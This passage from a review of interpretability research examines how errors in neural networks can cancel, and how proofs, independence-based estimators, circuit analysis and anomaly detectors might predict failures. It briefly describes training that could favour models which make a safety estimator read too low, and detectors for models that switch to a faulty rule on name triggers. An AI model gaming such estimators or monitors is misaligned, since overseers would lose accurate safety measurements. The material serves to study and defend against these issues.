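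Other researchers have extended the method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) seeks bounds for layers of neurons that do clock arithmetic, where the time to compute the bounds is proportional to the number of parameters. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare its explanation of a family of small networks with earlier explanations, which it argues were incomplete.

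In principle, researchers could also avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of several layers with a single set of features. The proof treats the features one at a time and bounds the error caused by their interactions. If a layer can enlarge an existing error by a factor of K and adds a new error e, then

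error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.1, the error bound after 12 layers is about 410, even if the actual errors largely cancel. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

The researchers reduced the interactions by training the crosscoder to describe each neuron's input mainly with one feature. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the performance achieved with the full description, up from 10 per cent before this training. This makes the description easier to use in a proof but doesn't reduce the model's own errors.

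### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, had proposed a general principle for such estimates: presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. In a post about the paper, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that studies AI alignment, writes the default as

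E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y],

where E means the average. Applied to 10,000 disturbances of size 0.01 that average zero, the presumption gives a typical total of 1, where a proof could only rule out a total above 100.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that mathematicians already reason this way about numbers. Near one million, about one whole number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 1 were independent, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. In fact, no such pair exists near one million, because one of the two numbers is always even. The presumption of independence applies only until someone finds an argument like this one to correct the estimate.

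Failures are harder to notice when every correlation is weak. For n disturbances of typical size s, in which every pair has correlation ρ, the typical total is

s√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

If 10,000 disturbances of size 0.01 are independent, their total is typically about 1. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair raises that to about 10. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation in any one pair, but an estimate that assumes independence would be ten times too small.

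An estimate also should not be skewed by selective arguments, such as one that lists all the pairs of errors that reinforce each other and omits those that offset each other. Christiano and colleagues left open the problem of finding a method that accepts sound arguments about dependence but not spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops one requirement, that a method should not be able to predict its own errors. If considering one more argument will predictably raise an estimate by 3, the estimate should already be 3 higher.

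*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns the principle into a working method for networks with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output by tracking the averages and variances of the neurons from layer to layer, and the relations among small groups of neurons. The usual method is sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs. For layers of 256 neurons and the same amount of computation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

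One of their experiments shows how a mistaken assumption about dependence can ruin an estimate. Covariance measures how far two neurons vary together. For different neurons in a layer of 256, it is typically of the order of 1/√256, or about 0.06. The cube of this is about 0.0002, which the method can neglect. But a neuron's covariance with itself is around 1, so its cube is also around 1 and can't be neglected. When the researchers removed the corrections for this and a related effect, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

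The method also estimates the probability of rare outputs well. Sampling with 5,695 inputs will usually miss an event that happens once in half a million. With similar computation, the method estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30 per cent. This could help to find cases where errors align instead of cancelling, which ordinary testing would miss, but the researchers tested the method only on random networks.

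Training selects weights for their combined effect, so it can make their errors depend on one another, much as tuning a climate model can link its sensitivity to its aerosol forcing. If errors cancel unusually well on the training inputs, an estimate of the total error that assumes independence will be too high there, and it may be too low on inputs where the errors align. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the partly trained weights were no longer independent. They propose dividing a network's weights into a structured part, chosen by training, and a random remainder.

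According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to use such methods to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would be a form of tuning, and it could favour models whose hidden correlations make the estimate too low over models that are actually safer. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained to lower its estimate. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary among the cases still to be solved.

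## Whether failures on new inputs can be predicted from inside the network

In the imaginary network that adds numbers, a group of neurons cancels an attention head's error of ten, but only on two-digit numbers. To warn of the failure before anyone tries a three-digit number, a researcher would have to:

1. find the head and the neurons;
2. measure the error of each one separately;
3. establish that the errors cancel on two-digit numbers;
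4. identify a change in the input, here an extra digit, that affects the neurons but not the head.

Researchers can often find components that matter for a task, but their methods tend to select those that produce right answers. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which offers guarantees about the stability of circuits, reports that circuits from an image classifier were 95 per cent accurate when run alone, compared with 78 per cent for the whole network. Such circuits must leave out whatever causes many of the network's mistakes. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small has the same weakness.

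Measuring each component's error requires a standard for what that component should contribute. Researchers have one for ensembles, where every network predicts the same target, but rarely for a component deep inside a language model. They can test for cancellation by ablating components one at a time, as long as they allow for self-repair. Identifying the input change is harder, because it requires knowing what makes each component respond. Researchers can sometimes learn this, as they did for the arithmetic neurons that follow simple rules. No published study seems to have completed all four steps for a language model.

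### Equal scores, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explain why a good score on examples held back from training may not be enough. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score about equally well on such examples.

A small model shows how this lets errors cancel. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and the model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, where training chooses a and b. In every training example the two inputs are equal, so any a and b that add up to 2 give the right answer every time.

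| a | b | Prediction for 3 and 3 | Prediction for 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The last two models each contain two errors that cancel whenever the inputs are equal. Held-back examples from the same source also have equal inputs, so all three models get a perfect score on them, however many the developer tests.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They kept the design and training data fixed and varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the random numbers used in training. They compared the networks on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some stress tests compare accuracy across groups, such as people with different skin types. Others change the whole test set, for example by adding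 noise to the images, or alter single inputs and check whether the output changes as it should. In all four areas, networks with nearly the same scores on the ordinary test behaved differently on stress tests.

This variation distinguishes underspecification from a flaw in the training data that would mislead every network. As an example of such a flaw, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any network trained to do well on those images would tend to use the marks.

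Underspecification doesn't show that errors cancel, since two networks can also differ because they rely on different shortcuts. But it suggests training several networks and seeing where they disagree on new inputs, which is inexpensive if the networks are small. If two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may share a mistake. The largest language models are too expensive to train repeatedly for this check.

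### Predicting which answers will be wrong

If networks with the same score can work differently inside, looking inside might help to predict which answers will be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B with five tasks. The model had to complete sentences with a name, decide whether a price lay between two limits (PriceTag), recall facts (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) and follow instructions (UnlearnHP). The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or using names from another language.

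Both of their methods start from an account of how the model solves the task when it is right. In the name task, this account includes a variable that records whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. To find the pattern of activity that carries this variable, the researchers search for one that changes the answer as the account implies when it is copied from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another.

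Counterfactual simulation copies this pattern from a new sentence into runs on familiar sentences. If the right name in the new sentence came second, each of those runs should produce the second name in its own sentence. The more reliably this happens, the higher the method's estimate that the model's answer to the new sentence is right. Value probing trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the pattern. If the classifier gives similar probabilities to the right name having come first and second, the method predicts a mistake.

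Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and with ordinary probes. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using internal activity, whether or not that activity affects the answer. Each method's score is how often it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives some of the results after the inputs changed. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions of the score.

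| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. An ordinary probe scored 0.955 on PriceTag with familiar inputs but 0.627 with the new currency, so access to internal activity isn't enough by itself to predict failures on new inputs. The probe may have learned signs of a wrong answer specific to the familiar inputs.

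The gains depend on knowing the mechanism beforehand. For names and prices, Huang and colleagues could use mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out. The gain was small on the MMLU questions, which share little except their multiple-choice format. Even for prices, they had to specify how to find the answer in the model's text to reach a score of 0.856. A version that only compared the opening tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

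Counterfactual simulation could in principle detect when errors have stopped cancelling. When the imaginary network adds 200 and 150, the head contributes 360, the neurons don't fire, and the answer is 360. If a researcher copies the head's 360 into a run on two-digit numbers, the neurons fire and the answer becomes 350. The mismatch would correctly suggest that the original answer was wrong. But if the researcher copies the total from a layer after the neurons, both runs give 360 and the error goes undetected.

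The method also needs the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer as the model gives it but can't be used to predict which inputs will cause errors. Huang and colleagues chose changes that they already knew from ordinary testing would lower the model's accuracy.

### Prediction without a known mechanism

Other researchers have tried to predict failures from which components a network uses, without working out what those components do. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits, 36.4 per cent with English words, 17.9 per cent with Spanish words and 6.8 per cent with Italian words.

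For each model, De Varda and colleagues found the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for problems in digits, then measured how much those neurons contributed to each answer when the problems were in words. The answer was almost always wrong when they contributed little, and more likely to be right but still uncertain when they contributed a lot. The researchers conclude that failure is easier to predict than success. Compensating errors would produce the same asymmetry, since a familiar component can be active while the one that usually offsets its error is not, but the study doesn't test for this.

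Entropy, a much simpler measure, predicted whether answers were right as well as the neurons' contribution did, or better. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the model's components. In one Llama model, the neurons' contribution accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in whether English answers were right, and entropy for 11.9 per cent. The figures were 5.3 and 20.4 per cent in Spanish, and 6.0 and 11.1 per cent in Italian. The neurons' contribution still added some information that entropy lacked.

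Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, came closer to a forecast, because their method needs no examples of the new inputs. They studied 48 image classifiers on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. They extracted a circuit for each class of object, such as dogs, in each training style. A classifier's score was

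average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes,

where each comparison is between circuits from two different styles. A high score means that the network recognizes a dog in much the same way in a photograph and a painting, and not in the way it recognizes a horse.

The ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary test score, which is accuracy on held-back images from the training styles. On a larger collection with 345 classes, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.62. This is good evidence that circuits contain information about robustness that ordinary test scores don't contain.

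The method ranks whole networks, however, and doesn't predict which images a network will get wrong. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of styles grows. Their proof assumes that more accurate networks always have higher circuit scores, which they check only by experiment. It also assumes that the sampled styles are drawn independently from the same range as future styles, so it doesn't cover kinds of images outside that range.

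### A network that predicts orbits

Physicists could have exposed Drude's errors by checking a second quantity, the heat capacity of electrons. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, made a similar check on a neural network. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

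The researchers then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems and used a computer search to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

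Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb instead of a single law. But the test may be unfair, because the network received only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the network can hardly infer from positions, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The comparison model received the masses directly. Acceleration would have been a fairer quantity to predict, because it depends on the sun's mass and the distance, both of which can be worked out from an orbit. This objection doesn't explain the poor results in our own solar system, which has so few planets that the network could have learned a separate mass for each.

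A network can also predict orbits without representing force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his predictions did not depend on cancelling errors. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer learns a geometrical model like Kepler's when it receives many earlier positions, but learns one based on forces when it receives few and is modified to encourage it to treat space as continuous. The original network may therefore have had a sound method that differed from Newton's.

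Having a network output an intermediate quantity can show that its success rests on something other than the process it seems to model, but not that it rests on compensating errors. Vafa and colleagues found another possibility when they took a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it to output the whole board as well. The network often got the board wrong, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board because the mistakes were in squares that didn't affect them.

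Correcting a single square in the network's internal board could distinguish irrelevant errors from cancelling ones, because the correction would make the network get the legal moves wrong only if another error had been offsetting the one corrected. Retraining the network to report a board doesn't provide this test, because the network may not use the reported board to choose its moves.

### Detecting unusual internal activity

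A warning system might not need to identify any mechanism if it could detect that the network was working in an unusual way, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the imaginary network, the neurons fire on every two-digit problem, so a detector could flag problems where they don't. But a sound network might also show unfamiliar activity on three-digit numbers, and the detector can't identify which changes matter.

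In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models they had trained to use two methods. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", but used a faulty rule, which was sometimes right, when the name came from another set, such as "Bob". The researchers built the detectors from easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the detectors flagged the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

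One simple detector measures how far the network's activity is from its usual average, allowing for how much it normally varies. Others use the estimated effects of ablations, or the features found by sparse autoencoders. No detector worked for every model and task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best detector for each model averaged 0.936 for a Mistral model and 0.791 for a Llama model. These detectors also had access to unlabelled examples of the harder questions. On the Llama model's non-arithmetic tasks, all average scores were below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5.

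Questions on which the faulty rule gave the right answer are especially relevant to compensating errors, because the output alone can't reveal the faulty method. The Mistral detector scored 0.926 on those questions, almost as high as its 0.964 on questions where the two methods gave different answers. So internal activity can sometimes reveal that a right answer came from a different process.

The detector may have been responding to the names, though, rather than to the faulty rule. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with larger sets, a simple detector did worse or no better on every task but one. In ordinary use, the input is unlikely to contain a label that shows when the network has shifted to an unreliable method.

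### Finding an error without being able to correct it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information inside language models could be used to correct their errors in medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. The test used 400 short case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to detect only 65 of the hazards, but a probe of its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982.

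The researchers then tried to use this internal information to correct the model's answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass information through labelled medical concepts that a user can adjust. The table shows the results for hazards the models had originally missed and for those they had detected. For the last two methods, it shows results at the strongest settings the researchers tested.

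| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

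The corrections in the last two rows are the average difference in activity between hazards that Qwen detected and hazards it missed. At high strength they corrected more cases than they lost, but at a lower strength the two numbers were equal. Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than switching off random ones. Since the random changes did about as much damage, general disruption is a simpler explanation for the losses in Steerling than the removal of one of two errors that had been cancelling.

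Basu and colleagues think raising the hazard features had no effect because later layers compensated for the change. They didn't test this explanation, and the intervention could also have been too weak or failed to work as intended.

Their measurement of the model's mistakes has a more serious problem. A program searched each answer for phrases that recommend urgent action, but it failed to recognise some, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. Around half of its supposed misses may therefore have been detections. The researchers say this doesn't bias their comparison of methods, because they scored all the answers in the same way. But they calculated the corrections in the last two rows from the supposed misses, so those corrections may partly reflect differences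 in wording.

The study still shows that a researcher can find information about an error without having a reliable way to correct it. The probe may be more useful as a separate alarm, as Basu and colleagues suggest. It could flag cases for a clinician to review where the internal activity indicates a hazard but the answer doesn't mention one.

### Whether behavioural testing is enough

A sceptic could say that researchers should instead test networks on more varied inputs. Stress tests need no theory of the network's components, and they found the failures that Huang and colleagues later predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, acknowledges that methods examining only inputs and outputs perform strongly.

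In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using the same queries. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. An AI agent received a model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability method for the same ten inputs.

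When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each field raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

This result supports the sceptic, but it doesn't compare interpretability with the best stress testing. The inputs were random, whereas a good tester would change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. With ten fields, that takes only eleven queries per starting input. The agents also had to predict answers to inputs of the same kind as the examples, so the study doesn't show which approach better predicts failures under a distribution shift. No published work seems to test that with equal effort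 on both approaches.

The usual reply to the sceptic is that nobody can test inputs they haven't thought of. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from a different source. In the small model that multiplies its inputs by a and b, even a million examples with equal inputs would not reveal that 5 and −3 are the wrong values for a and b.

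This is a good argument that behavioural tests are not enough, but most current internal methods have a similar limitation. Counterfactual simulation needs the new input, and researchers usually find circuits using familiar inputs. Worst-case bounds cover every possible input, but they give useful guarantees only for very small networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a network could let researchers anticipate its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but concedes that detecting such failures remains a significant challenge for interpretability.

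At present, the sceptic seems right about most practical testing. Stress tests are simpler and find many failures, and measures such as entropy can match more elaborate internal ones. Interpretability has a clearer advantage when it reveals the conditions under which a component works. A researcher who knew that the correcting neurons fire only on two-digit numbers could predict a failure on every longer number without trying any. A single test on a three-digit number would check the prediction. A tester who had never thought of longer numbers would also know to try them.
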